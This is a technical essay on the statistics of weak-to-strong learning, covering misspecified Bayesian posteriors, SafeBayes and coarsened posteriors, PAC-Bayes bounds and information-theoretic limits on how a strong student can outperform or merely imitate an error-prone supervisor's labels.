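Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to very rich sets of candidates and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. Apart from technical requirements, two conditions are enough for it to lie within a distance r of the closest candidate after n observations. The prior must put at least e^(−Lnr²) of its mass very near that candidate, for some constant L, and the other candidates must be few enough to fit into about e^(nr²) groups that the data can tell apart from it. The first condition becomes easier to meet as n grows, so an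 imitator with a prior of 2^-120 eventually meets it, and its low prior only affects how long that takes. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that some prior mass near the closest candidate is not enough by itself when the model is wrong.

Misspecification can also be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that in regression, where the aim is to estimate a curve from noisy measurements, a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still recover the right curve. A student with weak labels is worse off, because its supervisor's errors don't average out. A supervisor that classifies whales as fish mislabels them the same way every time, so the closest candidate is also wrong.

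### A supervisor that the student cannot imitate

The closest candidate is the imitator only if the student's candidates include the imitator. A student can have every hypothesis its supervisor has, and many more, and still lack the imitator. Suppose a weak model gives equal probability to two hypotheses about a coin, that it always lands heads and that it always lands tails. The trainers sample the weak model afresh for each label, so the labels are mixed, for example heads, tails, tails, heads, tails. The student's hypotheses include both "always heads" and "always tails", but not a fair coin. Dividing its probability between the two doesn't solve the problem, because the student still assigns no probability to mixed flips. If it allows for no errors, the first two different labels rule out all its hypotheses.

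A student that can only believe one answer or the other can become more accurate than a supervisor that gives a mixture of the two, if the right answer is more common. If the weak model gives the right answer in 90% of samples and a particular wrong answer in 10%, and the student assumes 20% noise, each label adds on average 1.6 bits of evidence for the right answer. After ten labels, the odds in its favour are about 65,000 to 1.

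A sufficiently strong student would have the 90–10 mixture among its hypotheses and, with enough labels, would learn to reproduce it. This is a reason to expect mimicry from very strong students given very many labels. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, though, larger students still copied fewer errors. Reproducing a mixture also does less damage than reproducing a fixed mistake, because a student that has learned the 90–10 odds exactly can be right every time by always giving the more probable answer.

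### When the posterior misses even the closest concept

The convergence theorems also don't rule out that the student will fail to find the concept that fits the labels best. Grünwald and Langford constructed a case where this happens, with an error rate near 36% when 20% was possible.

All the bad concepts answer the easy questions correctly, and their answers to the hard ones are in effect independent coin tosses, so an error rate of 36% means that 72% of the questions are hard. A given bad concept matches all n labels with probability 2^(−0.72n), so the student has to go through about 2^(0.72n) of them to find one that does. If the prior falls off slowly, roughly as 1/k for the k-th concept, encoding that matching concept takes about 0.72n bits. The good concept fails to match 20% of the labels, and encoding the labels with it at its best-fitting noise rate takes h(0.2) × n bits, which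 is also 0.72n. If the bad concepts err slightly less than 36% of the time, the matching bad concept needs fewer bits than the good one, so the student prefers it at every sample size. That concept fails on the next batch of labels, but by then the student can find another bad concept that matches all the labels so far.

The gap between the two error rates is widest, at 16 percentage points, when the good concept errs on 20% of the labels. Grünwald and Langford show that the result also holds if the good concept is the best possible rule and errs only on hard questions, as one would expect of a weak supervisor. The student goes wrong by assuming the same noise rate on every question. The failure can't occur if the set of concepts is finite, or simple enough to have a finite VC dimension, though a finite set guarantees only that the student eventually succeeds. *Minimum Description Length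 Revisited* (2019), a review of later work, notes that with finitely many models a Bayesian method can still choose very bad ones at fairly large sample sizes.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, found the same behaviour in a more natural problem. They fitted polynomial curves to 100 points when the correct curve was a flat line at zero. About half the points were scattered around the line with Gaussian noise, and the others lay at a single spot exactly on it. The model assumed equal noise everywhere, and its posterior produced a needlessly wavy curve, even though the exact points seem easy to fit. In their main experiments, the posterior shifted to increasingly complex models as the amount of data grew.

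### Giving the labels less weight

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power λ between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^λ

Setting λ = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and λ = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In the literature, λ is called the learning rate, but it is not directly related to the step size in neural-network training. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that for some regression models with a fixed noise level, choosing λ is the same as choosing how strongly to penalise large coefficients.

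They set λ with an algorithm called SafeBayes. For each candidate value, the algorithm goes through the data in order. At every step it forms the posterior from the earlier data and records how badly a concept drawn at random from that posterior predicts the next observation, on average. It selects the λ with the lowest total. Ordinary Bayesian practice instead scores the *average* prediction of all the concepts, and that score can be excellent even when nearly every individual concept is bad, because their mistakes cancel. On the 100 points, SafeBayes chose a λ of about 0.4 and recovered a nearly flat curve. Grünwald had earlier proved that, under certain conditions, a time-averaged version of the SafeBayes posterior converges to the distribution closest to the data source.

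This guarantee helps little with weak labels, because the closest distribution is the imitator. SafeBayes lowers λ when the posterior is spread over many concepts that disagree. In the running example the posterior is nearly always concentrated, first on the true concept and then on the imitator, so SafeBayes would have little reason to lower λ. Once the imitator leads, its log loss is 0.32 bits per label, compared with 0.72 for the true concept, so λ = 1 scores best because it reaches the imitator soonest.

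The trainers could still choose λ by hand. An exponent multiplies the weight of every label, so the imitator draws level after 250/λ labels:

| λ | Cost of a mismatch | Labels to overtake "always yes" | Labels until the imitator draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 25 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 50 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 bits | 250 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 bits | 2,500 | 25,000 |

Any constant λ above zero only postpones the crossing, and it slows useful learning by the same factor. With a fixed noise rate, lowering λ is equivalent to distrusting the supervisor more. For example, λ = 0.5 at η = 0.2 gives the same odds between concepts as λ = 1 at η = 1/3. The one real gain from a lower λ is that the crossing comes after more labels, so the number of errors fluctuates less in relative terms. The crossing comes within roughly 30 labels of the 250th at λ = 1, and within roughly 100 of the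 2,500th at λ = 0.1.

### Limiting the total influence of the labels

The true concept remains more probable than the imitator as long as λ × n is below 250. With the 13,000 labels that Burns and colleagues used in one experiment, λ must be below about 0.019. For the true concept to remain more probable with any number of labels, the exponent λ must shrink as n grows.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive such a rule. They assume that someone has slightly corrupted the data, so a statistician shouldn't condition on having observed exactly these data. Instead, the statistician should condition on the uncorrupted data being *close* to the observed ones, with the size of "close" itself uncertain. The result is approximately an ordinary posterior in which n observations count as only

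1 / (1/n + 1/α)

observations, a number that never exceeds α. In their simplest example, the question is whether a coin is fair, and corruption may shift the share of heads by about 2 percentage points, which leads to α = 1,250. If the observed share is 51%, the standard posterior eventually becomes certain that the coin is biased, while the coarsened one continues to regard it as probably fair. At 56%, both reject fairness.

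In the running example, a limit of α = 200 would keep the true concept at least 20 bits ahead of the full imitator, however many labels the student sees. With α = 300, the imitator would catch up after 1,500 labels.

An informal 2025 analysis of weak-to-strong learning, which also contains the coin example about mixtures, reaches a similar prescription through different reasoning. It proposes that the student treat each weak label as "virtual evidence", multiplying the odds by a modest factor, such as two, rather than accepting the label as fact. If the factor were the same for every label, the student would still end up copying its supervisor, only later, just as with a constant λ. The proposal therefore bounds the labels' total influence, so that each additional label counts for much less than the earlier ones.

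In the running example, the labels' influence must decline fast enough to keep the sum of their weights below 500 bits, because one fifth of that sum goes to the imitator. If the weights are 2 bits, 1 bit, two thirds of a bit and so on, the sum has no upper limit, and the imitator eventually wins, though only after some 10^108 labels. If the weights also start at 2 bits but each is 99% of the one before, the sum never exceeds 200 bits. Such schemes make the outcome depend on which labels come first, whereas Miller and Dunson's rule reduces the weight of all labels equally.

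The 2025 analysis has several acknowledged limitations. It doesn't define how to measure a label's influence on a real student, and it gives no additional reason to expect the student to exceed human ability or handle questions unlike those in training. Even a bounded amount of evidence can still teach the student a wrong pattern.

A more practical objection is that someone has to choose the bound, and the right value depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Miller and Dunson set α from a rough idea of how large the corruption is. If errors could shift the share of "yes" labels by 20 points, their formula for the coin gives an α of 12.5, which is too small to overcome even the 15-bit head start of "always yes". In the running example, α has to be above 25 for the student to reject "always yes". It could be as high as 250 if the full imitator were the only danger, but the concept that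 copies the negation errors catches up after 42 labels, so α has to be below 42. Other rivals can leave no value that works. For example, a concept that starts 15 bits ahead of the truth and disagrees with it on only 20% of questions takes about 63 labels to reject, if the supervisor's error rate on those questions is also 20%. A bound high enough to reject that concept is too high to keep out the negation errors.

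The trainers cannot find the window from the weak labels, because every additional label makes imitation look better. They could find it with a set of reliably labelled questions that includes some the supervisor gets wrong, by trying several bounds and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on that set. They cannot assemble such a set for tasks that no person can check.

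## What PAC-Bayes bounds say about weak labels

The posteriors so far all depend on the student's likelihood, which may describe the supervisor badly. PAC-Bayes theorems (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") don't need a likelihood. They bound a trained student's error on new questions, whatever the training method, using its fit to the training labels, the number of labels, and how far training moved it from its prior. When the labels come from a weak supervisor, though, the error they bound is disagreement with the supervisor.

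### The theorem

Let P be a prior over concepts, and let n labelled examples be drawn independently from one source. A standard bound due to McAllester, given here in a refined form discussed by Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution Q over concepts at once:

error(Q) ≤ training error(Q) + sqrt( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) )

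Here error(Q) is the average error rate on new examples when each answer comes from a concept drawn at random from Q, and the training error is the same average over the n examples. The KL divergence uses natural logarithms, so its value is 0.693 times its value in bits. For a student certain of one concept c, it equals ln(1/P(c)), which is 13.9 for the running example's true concept and 83.2 for the imitator. The number δ is the risk of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails, and it is 0.05 in all the examples below. The confidence term, ln(2√n/δ), is small, at 6.0 for 100 labels and 8.3 for 10,000.

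The literature calls Q the posterior, but Q need not come from Bayes' rule. It can come from gradient descent, early stopping or even a guess. P need not express anyone's beliefs either. If P is badly chosen, the bound is still valid but may be vacuous, for example guaranteeing only that the error is below 140%. If P is chosen to minimize the expected KL term over samples, that term equals the mutual information between the labels and the trained student, which leads to separate limits on what the student can learn from the labels.

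However, P must be fixed before the labels are seen. If someone waited for 100 labels and then put all of P on a concept that fits them and guesses on everything else, the KL term and the training error would both be zero. The formula would then give an error bound of 17.3% for a student that does no better than chance. Pretraining can supply P because it comes before the weak labels, but the guarantee would no longer apply if the pretraining corpus contained the same labelled questions.

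### Why the bound holds

The proof starts with one concept chosen in advance. Let p be its error rate on new examples and p̂ its error rate on the sample of n examples, and let kl(p̂‖p) be the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p̂ and p. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use Maurer's result that the average of e^(n × kl(p̂‖p)) over all possible samples is at most 2√n. Large gaps between p̂ and p are therefore rare.

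Averaging this quantity over the concepts as well, weighted by P, leaves the limit of 2√n unchanged. This step requires P to be independent of the sample. By Markov's inequality, the P-weighted average exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ.

A change of measure carries the result from P to the student that training produced. In a weighted average of positive numbers, no single term can exceed the total. So if the average is at most 2√n/δ, the quantity for any particular concept c is at most 2√n/δ divided by P(c). Taking logarithms gives

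n × kl(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/P(c)) + ln(2√n/δ)

which is the theorem for a student certain of c. An inequality by Donsker and Varadhan extends it to every Q, with KL(Q‖P) in place of ln(1/P(c)). The result is the Seeger–Langford bound. Since 2(p − p̂)² is never more than kl(p̂‖p), it implies the simpler square-root bound above.

A low prior therefore costs a concept the same number of bits here as in Bayes' rule, although nobody has assumed a noise rate.

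### From agreement to accuracy

The proof does not require the labels to be correct. If the supervisor labels independently drawn questions, the theorem applies in full, but "error" now means the disagreement d, the rate at which the student's answers differ from the supervisor's. To learn anything about accuracy, we have to convert d into true error, and the conversion depends on how the supervisor errs.

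Suppose there are two possible answers and the supervisor's errors are independent random flips at a known rate ε, equally common for both answers. The student disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong, so

d = true error × (1 − ε) + (1 − true error) × ε

and therefore

true error = (d − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the running example with random flips, the square-root bound limits the true concept's disagreement with the weak labels to 0.233 after 10,000 labels, which converts to a true error of at most 5.5%. About 725 labels are enough to certify that the student beats its 80%-accurate supervisor.

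The conversion is sensitive to the estimate of the flip rate ε. If the trainers believe the flip rate is 22% when it is 20%, the same 0.233 converts to 2.4%, which is lower than the evidence supports. An estimate of 15% gives 11.9%, which is safe but loose. Dividing by 1 − 2ε also multiplies the slack in the bound by 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and by 5 at 40%.

For systematic errors of unknown form, only the triangle inequality is available:

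true error ≤ d + ε

This bound can never show that the student beats its supervisor, because d is at least zero and so the right-hand side is at least ε. With unlimited labels, a perfect copy of the supervisor gets the lowest error bound, 20%, while the true concept gets 40% even though it makes no errors.

The exact relation shows what is missing. With two possible answers, let s be the share of disagreements in which the student is right. Each of those removes one of the supervisor's errors, and each of the others adds a new one, so

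true error = ε + d × (1 − 2s)

The student beats its supervisor if and only if s, the fraction of their disagreements in which the student is right, is above one half. PAC-Bayes bounds d, the rate at which they disagree, but not s. Suppose the supervisor gets 20% of questions wrong. A concept that disagrees with it on exactly those questions can have no errors, while one that disagrees on another 20%, all of which the supervisor gets right, errs on 40%. If the two concepts have equal priors, PAC-Bayes gives them the same bound.

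Bounds designed for weak supervision can fail in a similar way. Lang and colleagues examine a two-class example in which coarse rules label only some of the inputs. If the labels have error rate α, an earlier bound by Fu and others limits the student's error on the labelled inputs to 4α(1 − α). When α = 0.2, the bound is 0.64, more than three times the labels' error rate.

A few correct labels can bound the student's true error, which no number of weak labels can do alone. A student that errs on 20% of questions has a 4.4% chance of answering all of 14 random ones correctly. So if the trained student correctly answers 14 freshly drawn, reliably labelled questions, the trainers can conclude with 95% confidence that its error is below 20%. For tasks that no person can check, the trainers cannot get even those 14 reliable labels.

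### Minimising the bound

Since the theorem holds for every Q at once, a natural way to train is to choose the Q with the lowest bound. When the supervisor's errors are systematic, this selects the imitator once labels are plentiful. The table applies both forms of the theorem to the running example, assuming the supervisor errs on exactly 20% of the sample. Each entry is an upper limit on disagreement with the supervisor.

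| Labels | True concept, square-root bound | Imitator, square-root bound | True concept, Seeger–Langford | Imitator, Seeger–Langford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 300 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

At 100 labels, the imitator's KL divergence of 83.2 outweighs its perfect fit. The square-root bounds start to favour the imitator at about 307 labels, not far from the 250 found for a Bayesian student with a fixed noise rate. The Seeger–Langford bounds do so at about 152, close to the 139 found with best-fitting noise rates. The sharper Seeger–Langford theorem favours imitation sooner because the square-root bound is especially loose when training error is near zero, as the imitator's is.

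The bound favors partial imitators even sooner. The concept that copies only the supervisor's negation errors takes 30 bits and disagrees with 8% of labels, so its square-root bound is lower than the true concept's from about 19 labels onwards. Both bounds are about 0.9 at that point, so this concept already has the lower bound before either bound guarantees anything useful.

Random flips are again much less dangerous. A concept that memorises the labels needs about 0.72 more bits for each additional label, so its square-root bound stays near 0.50 however many labels there are, while the true concept's bound falls towards 0.20.

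The student can also spread its probability over several concepts. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, analyse a bound by Catoni in which someone sets a "temperature" T before seeing the data:

error(Q) ≤ training error(Q) + T × ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) + 1/(8nT)

The distribution Q over concepts that minimises the bound is the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies each concept's prior by e^(−training error/T). When T = 1/(n × ln((1 − η)/η)), this is the Bayesian posterior for an assumed noise rate η, so ordinary Bayesian updating is one case of minimising the bound.

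If T is instead chosen to give the true concept the tightest guarantee, each mismatch with a label counts 1.7 bits against a concept at 100 labels but only 0.17 at 10,000. Each label therefore gets less weight as labels accumulate, much as in the robust methods discussed earlier. But the labels' total influence still grows with the square root of n, so the imitator's posterior weight catches up with the true concept's at about 890 labels. Miller and Dunson's rule keeps the total influence below a fixed limit, but a bound on disagreement does not justify such a limit.

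### The prior mass a guarantee requires

A PAC-Bayes guarantee is only useful if the prior already gives enough weight to concepts that will fit the labels. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate how much. To certify an error of G with Catoni's bound, the prior must give at least

α × e^(−2G²n) / δ

of its mass to concepts with training error at most G/(1 − α). This holds for every α between 0 and 1. No prior can certify a G below sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 12% at 100 labels.

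MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, illustrates the condition. Certifying a 1.5% error from 60,000 images, with δ = 0.035, requires a prior mass above 5.3 × 10^-12 on predictors that get fewer than 1.65% of the training images wrong. This requirement is hard to satisfy without knowledge of digits. Guessing every image at random would reach this accuracy with a probability below 10^-50000. A prior that sorted the images perfectly into 20 clusters and then labelled the clusters at random would still give such predictors a mass of only 1.9 × 10^-20.

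With weak labels, the "good" predictors in this condition are the ones that predict the supervisor's labels. With α = 1/2, certifying a disagreement of 7% from 10,000 labels requires a prior mass of at least about 2^-138 on concepts that mismatch at most 14% of the labels. The imitator's prior mass of 2^-120 is enough by itself. The true concept mismatches 20% of the labels, so raising its prior does not help meet the condition.

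If the errors are random flips, a high prior on the truth does help. By combining the square-root bound with the conversion for random flips, we can find the smallest prior at which we can certify that the true concept beats a supervisor that errs 20% of the time. This minimum is about 2^-11 at 500 labels, 2^-31 at 1,000 and 2^-400 at 10,000. The true concept's prior of one in a million, or about 2^-20, is therefore too low at 500 labels but more than high enough at 1,000.

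Picard-Weibel and colleagues also show that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best attainable guarantee depends only on how training error is distributed under the prior. The structure of the concepts and the process that generated the data affect this guarantee only through that distribution. They conclude that such a bound can show that a learner generalises but not why, because the explanation lies in how the prior came to favour good concepts.

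The theorem can't supply that prior. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. If it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But for each of the 19 possible values at 0, exactly 19^15 functions fit the three observations, so a learner that gives every function equal prior mass learns nothing from them about the value at 0. They argue that experience with earlier problems can't remove the need for a prior, because generalising from old problems to new ones is itself a learning problem.

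### Bounds for real networks

These bounds were long vacuous for modern neural networks, which have far more parameters than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained what they believed to be the first informative bounds for such networks. They trained networks on a two-class version of MNIST, then used gradient descent to find a broad bell-shaped distribution of weights around the trained solution that minimised the PAC-Bayes bound. If a large region of weights works about as well as the solution, the weights don't need to be specified precisely, which keeps the KL divergence low. The resulting bounds on the error rate were 16–22%, while a simple test on held-out data gave about 3%.

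Many later researchers tightened such bounds by using part of the data to construct the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since most of the learning then happens when the prior is constructed. They re-examined fourteen published results of this type, and in thirteen of them a plain test on the data not used to construct the prior gave a better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound.

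Another approach uses the description-length prior of the running example, 2^-L, where L is the length in bits of a code that reconstructs the model. The code can describe the whole model or only the changes made to a pretrained one, and this choice greatly affects the bound.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes whole models, starting from an untrained network. During training, the model to be coded generates candidate training samples, and a second model, trained on real data, selects among them. The code records only the selections, so it uses bits only where the two models differ. Anyone with the code can repeat the training to recover the coded model, but not the second one. For language models trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, the codes take around one bit per parameter. The resulting guarantees for billion-parameter models are tighter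 than those from compressing every weight to 4 bits, even on the generous assumption that this compression loses no accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The bound was best after about one pass, because after that the code length grew faster than the training loss fell. The same could happen when a network is trained for many passes over weak labels, although they did not study that case.

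Weak-to-strong learning starts from a pretrained model, so the relevant code describes only the changes to that model. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use such a code for models that judge whether a chatbot's response is safe. They freeze a model trained for this task and adjust it through very few extra parameters. In their most compact version, the whole adjustment to an 8-billion-parameter model takes 80 bits, 64 for the extra parameters and 16 for their common scale. Under the square-root bound, 80 bits add about 20 percentage points to the error limit with 792 labels, the size of their smallest dataset, and about 1 point with 300,567, the size of their largest.

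On the largest dataset, the compact method certified error rates of 17–23%. Standard low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), with descriptions of 0.8 to 28 million bits, gave only vacuous bounds but was 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate on test questions. Across five models, the description length of the adjustment predicted the tightness of the bound better than model size did. This is consistent with the view that a short adjustment is enough when the pretrained model already has the ability, though these models had already been trained specifically as safety judges.

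Researchers have applied the same approach to other ways of adapting models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also counts only the update from the pretrained checkpoint. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of optimised prompts and uses more informative priors to keep the bounds useful when there are few examples.

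Lamb and colleagues assume that every label is correct. If a weak supervisor supplied the labels, the same certificate would guarantee agreement with that supervisor. In the running example, limiting the adjustment to 80 bits would exclude the 120-bit full imitator but not the 30-bit concept that copies the negation errors.

### Whether a bound exists for weak-to-strong learning

There appears to be no published PAC-Bayes bound for weak-to-strong learning itself, though a specialised one may exist. Much of the recent theory that Li and Cai cite uses other tools, such as random-feature models and bias-variance decompositions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses KL divergence, but to compare models' predictions, not to measure how far a student has moved from its prior over concepts.

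A useful bound of this kind would have to limit both d and s, the share of disagreements in which the student is right. That requires an assumption about where the supervisor errs or which concepts the student can represent. With such assumptions, more disagreement can strengthen the guarantee. In the misfit bounds of *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), for example, the student's guaranteed improvement grows with its distance from the supervisor. PAC-Bayes could then account for the finite number of labels, but it would not supply the assumption about errors.

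## How many bits come from the labels and how many from the prior

Singling out a concept with prior probability p takes log2(1/p) bits. For the true concept in the running example, this is 20 bits, all of which the weak labels have to supply. A noisy label contains only a fraction of a bit about the concept, and the labels together cannot contain more information about the true concept than the supervisor has.

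### What one label is worth

A yes/no label contains at most one bit. If the supervisor flips labels at random at the weak error rate ε, the student cannot tell a flip from a correct answer, and this uncertainty uses up h(ε) of the bit. The rest is the label's capacity:

capacity = 1 − h(ε)

At an error rate of 20%, a label adds at most 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, so the student needs at least about 72 labels to collect 20 bits. It usually needs more, because a label adds the full 0.278 bits only if the remaining concepts that give "yes" have the same total probability as those that give "no". If 90% of the probability is on "no", the label adds about 0.10 bits on average.

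Capacity limits the expected KL divergence between posterior and prior when the true concept is drawn at random from the prior. The probability of a particular concept can rise faster than this average limit. If the student assumes a noise rate of 0.2, it gives every label a probability of at least 0.2, and the true concept gives it at most 0.8, so one label can raise that concept's probability by up to a factor of four, or 2 bits. Suppose nearly all of the prior is on "always no", and the true rule is "always yes" with a prior of one in a million. Each label then adds an average of 1.2 bits of evidence for the true rule, and about 17 labels are enough to offset the prior. This doesn't violate the capacity limit, because a rule drawn from this prior is almost always "always no", which leaves the student almost nothing to learn.

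The figure of 72 is realistic if the true concept has a great many unrelated rivals. Suppose the rest of the prior is on rules whose answers are in effect independent coin tosses. Each label then halves the rivals' combined weight on average, a loss of one bit, while the true concept loses 0.722 bits. The true concept therefore gains 0.278 bits per label relative to its rivals combined, and becomes as probable as all of them together after about 72 labels. Another 36 labels make it 1,000 times as probable as the rivals combined. This calculation applies to a single concept. The supervisor's errors may be systematic, as long as the rivals' answers are unrelated to them.

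If a student could already identify which questions the supervisor gets wrong, it could reverse those labels. Each label could then provide a full bit, and 20 labels might be enough.

### The range between finding the truth and losing it

With a fixed noise rate, the imitator catches up with the true concept after about 250 labels, as calculated earlier. The student can therefore identify the true concept after about 72 labels and keep favoring it until about 250. With best-fitting noise rates, this range ends at 139 labels.

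The table shows how the range changes with the supervisor's error rate when the prior advantage stays at 100 bits and the student assumes the correct noise rate.

| Weak error rate | Capacity per label | Labels to find the truth | Labels until the imitator draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.531 bits | 38 | 315 |
| 20% | 0.278 bits | 72 | 250 |
| 30% | 0.119 bits | 169 | 273 |
| 40% | 0.029 bits | 689 | 427 |

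A supervisor that is wrong 40% of the time still provides information about the true concept, but so slowly that the imitator overtakes the true concept before the student has found it.

At an error rate of 20%, the range exists only if the imitator takes at least 29 bits more than the truth. The full imitator easily meets this condition, but partial imitators may not. In the example where 12% of inputs are negation errors with a 10-bit pattern, the concept that copies them overtakes the truth after 42 labels. It outweighs all the unrelated rivals at about 58 labels, when it is already about 15 times as probable as the truth. The student therefore learns to copy the negation errors without ever settling on the true concept. Its error rate is then 12%, which is still better than its supervisor's 20%.

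Better pretraining can restore the range of label counts in which the student finds the true concept. If that concept had a prior of 2^-10, the student could find it after about 36 labels, before losing it at 42. A higher prior for the truth adds little protection against the full imitator, but it helps here because the student needs fewer labels. The range would also return if the negation pattern took more than about 17 bits to describe.

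### How many mistakes the student makes while learning

Fano's inequality gives a lower limit on the risk of choosing the wrong concept. If M concepts are equally probable and the labels contain I bits about which one is true, any learner chooses wrongly with probability at least

1 − (I + 1) / log2(M)

With 2^20 concepts and 20% of labels flipped at random, 36 labels contain at most 10 bits about the true concept, so even an ideal student chooses the wrong concept at least 45% of the time. After 60 labels, the minimum error rate is 12%, and a slightly sharper version of the inequality shows that 99% success requires at least 71 labels. These limits apply to the average over all concepts, because a learner that always guesses the same concept is always right when that concept is true.

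A student can also choose the wrong concept and still answer nearly every question correctly. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, therefore count wrong answers to new questions. In their model, the true concept is drawn from the prior, and the student predicts each answer before seeing the correct label.

Suppose the concepts that say "no" have 75% of the remaining probability. The label then provides h(0.25) = 0.81 bits on average. A student that follows the majority errs 25% of the time. A student that picks one of the remaining concepts at random, in proportion to its probability, errs 37.5% of the time. Haussler and colleagues prove that for both kinds of student

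h⁻¹(I) ≤ probability of a mistake ≤ I / 2

where I is the expected information in the next label and h⁻¹(I) is the error rate, at most one half, whose entropy is I. In this case the limits are 25% and 41%. A student that often makes mistakes must therefore be learning a lot from the labels, and the prior limits how much there is to learn.

With 2^20 equally probable concepts, the labels can provide at most 20 bits in total, so the student makes at most 10 mistakes on average, however many questions it answers. If the questions are drawn at random from one source, each label is expected to provide no more information than the one before, so the chance of a mistake after m labels is at most 10/m, or 1% after 1,000 labels.

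For a single concept with prior probability 2^-20, a student that follows the majority makes at most 20 mistakes. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, but the true concept's 2^-20 always remains.

Haussler and colleagues also limit how many mistakes a student can make with a wrong prior. If the true concept comes from a distribution Q while the student uses P, the limit on total mistakes for the majority-following student becomes the entropy of Q plus KL(Q‖P). Suppose the trainers always want one of 1,024 equally likely concepts, but the student spreads its prior evenly over 2^20. The entropy is 10 bits and the KL term adds another 10, so the limit is 20 mistakes. With the right prior it would be 5. The KL term accounts for only part of this difference, because the general limit for a wrong prior is also looser by a factor of two.

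These results assume correct labels, and Haussler and colleagues left noisy labels for later work. If the supervisor always repeats its errors, the same reasoning limits how many mistakes the student makes in predicting the *supervisor*. A majority-following student that assumes the labels contain no errors makes at most 120 such mistakes, because the imitator's prior is 2^-120.

### What the trained student reveals about its data

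Other work measures how much information the trained student retains about its training data. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) describes the underlying intuition that learners that use little information about their dataset must generalise. The usual measure is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bound the generalisation gap, which is the error on new examples minus the error on the training examples. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the bound is

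|expected gap| ≤ sqrt( I(data; student) / (2n) )

with the information in natural units, each equal to 1.44 bits. If the trained student contains 20 bits about its 1,000 labelled examples, the gap is at most 8.3 percentage points on average. If it contains 120 bits, the limit is 20 points.

A small gap is not enough for low error. As Xu and Raginsky point out, the expected error on new examples is the training error plus the gap, and reducing one often increases the other. For example, a student that ignores its labels has no gap, but it learns nothing from them.

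Like the PAC-Bayes bounds, this one measures error against the source that labelled the training data, so it does not account for wrong labels. Suppose a consistent supervisor provides so many labels that the student becomes the imitator whichever questions are in the sample. The trained student then carries no information about the sample, so the mutual information is zero. The training error and the gap are also zero, yet the student answers 20% of questions wrongly. A student that always ended at the true concept would have zero mutual information too. Mutual information therefore measures how much the student varies from one sample to another, not the 20 or 120 bits needed to pick out a concept.

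*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) applies such bounds to weak-to-strong training and recommends that the student's parameters not encode too much about the finite set of weak labels. This is a reasonable precaution against memorising random label flips, but it does not protect against the full imitator. The paper concludes that with unlimited data and a perfect fit to the weak labels, the student's performance falls to the supervisor's, so it also recommends keeping some disagreement between the two models.

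Mutual information is an average, so it gives weak guarantees for any one training run. A student could learn nothing from 19 training sets out of 20 and memorise the twentieth. To guarantee a gap below 10 points with 95% confidence, Xu and Raginsky's formula requires about 56,000 labels if the mutual information is 20 bits. The PAC-Bayes bound requires about 1,050 for a concept with a prior probability of one in a million, because it uses the bits for the concept that training produced. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) finds the same steep dependence on confidence: halving the allowed risk of failure doubles the required number of examples.

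Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, obtain a tighter bound from the information the student contains about each example separately. This bound is also easier to estimate in practice.

### What the supervisor does not know

The supervisor's labels depend on the true concept only through what the supervisor knows about it. The information therefore passes along a chain:

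true concept → supervisor → labels → student

According to the data-processing inequality, no step in such a chain can add information about the first item. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves a general version for anyone choosing from a finite set of actions. However we score the choices, a person who sees only a processed version of the evidence cannot do better on average than one who sees the original, because the second person could always process the evidence the same way and make the same choice.

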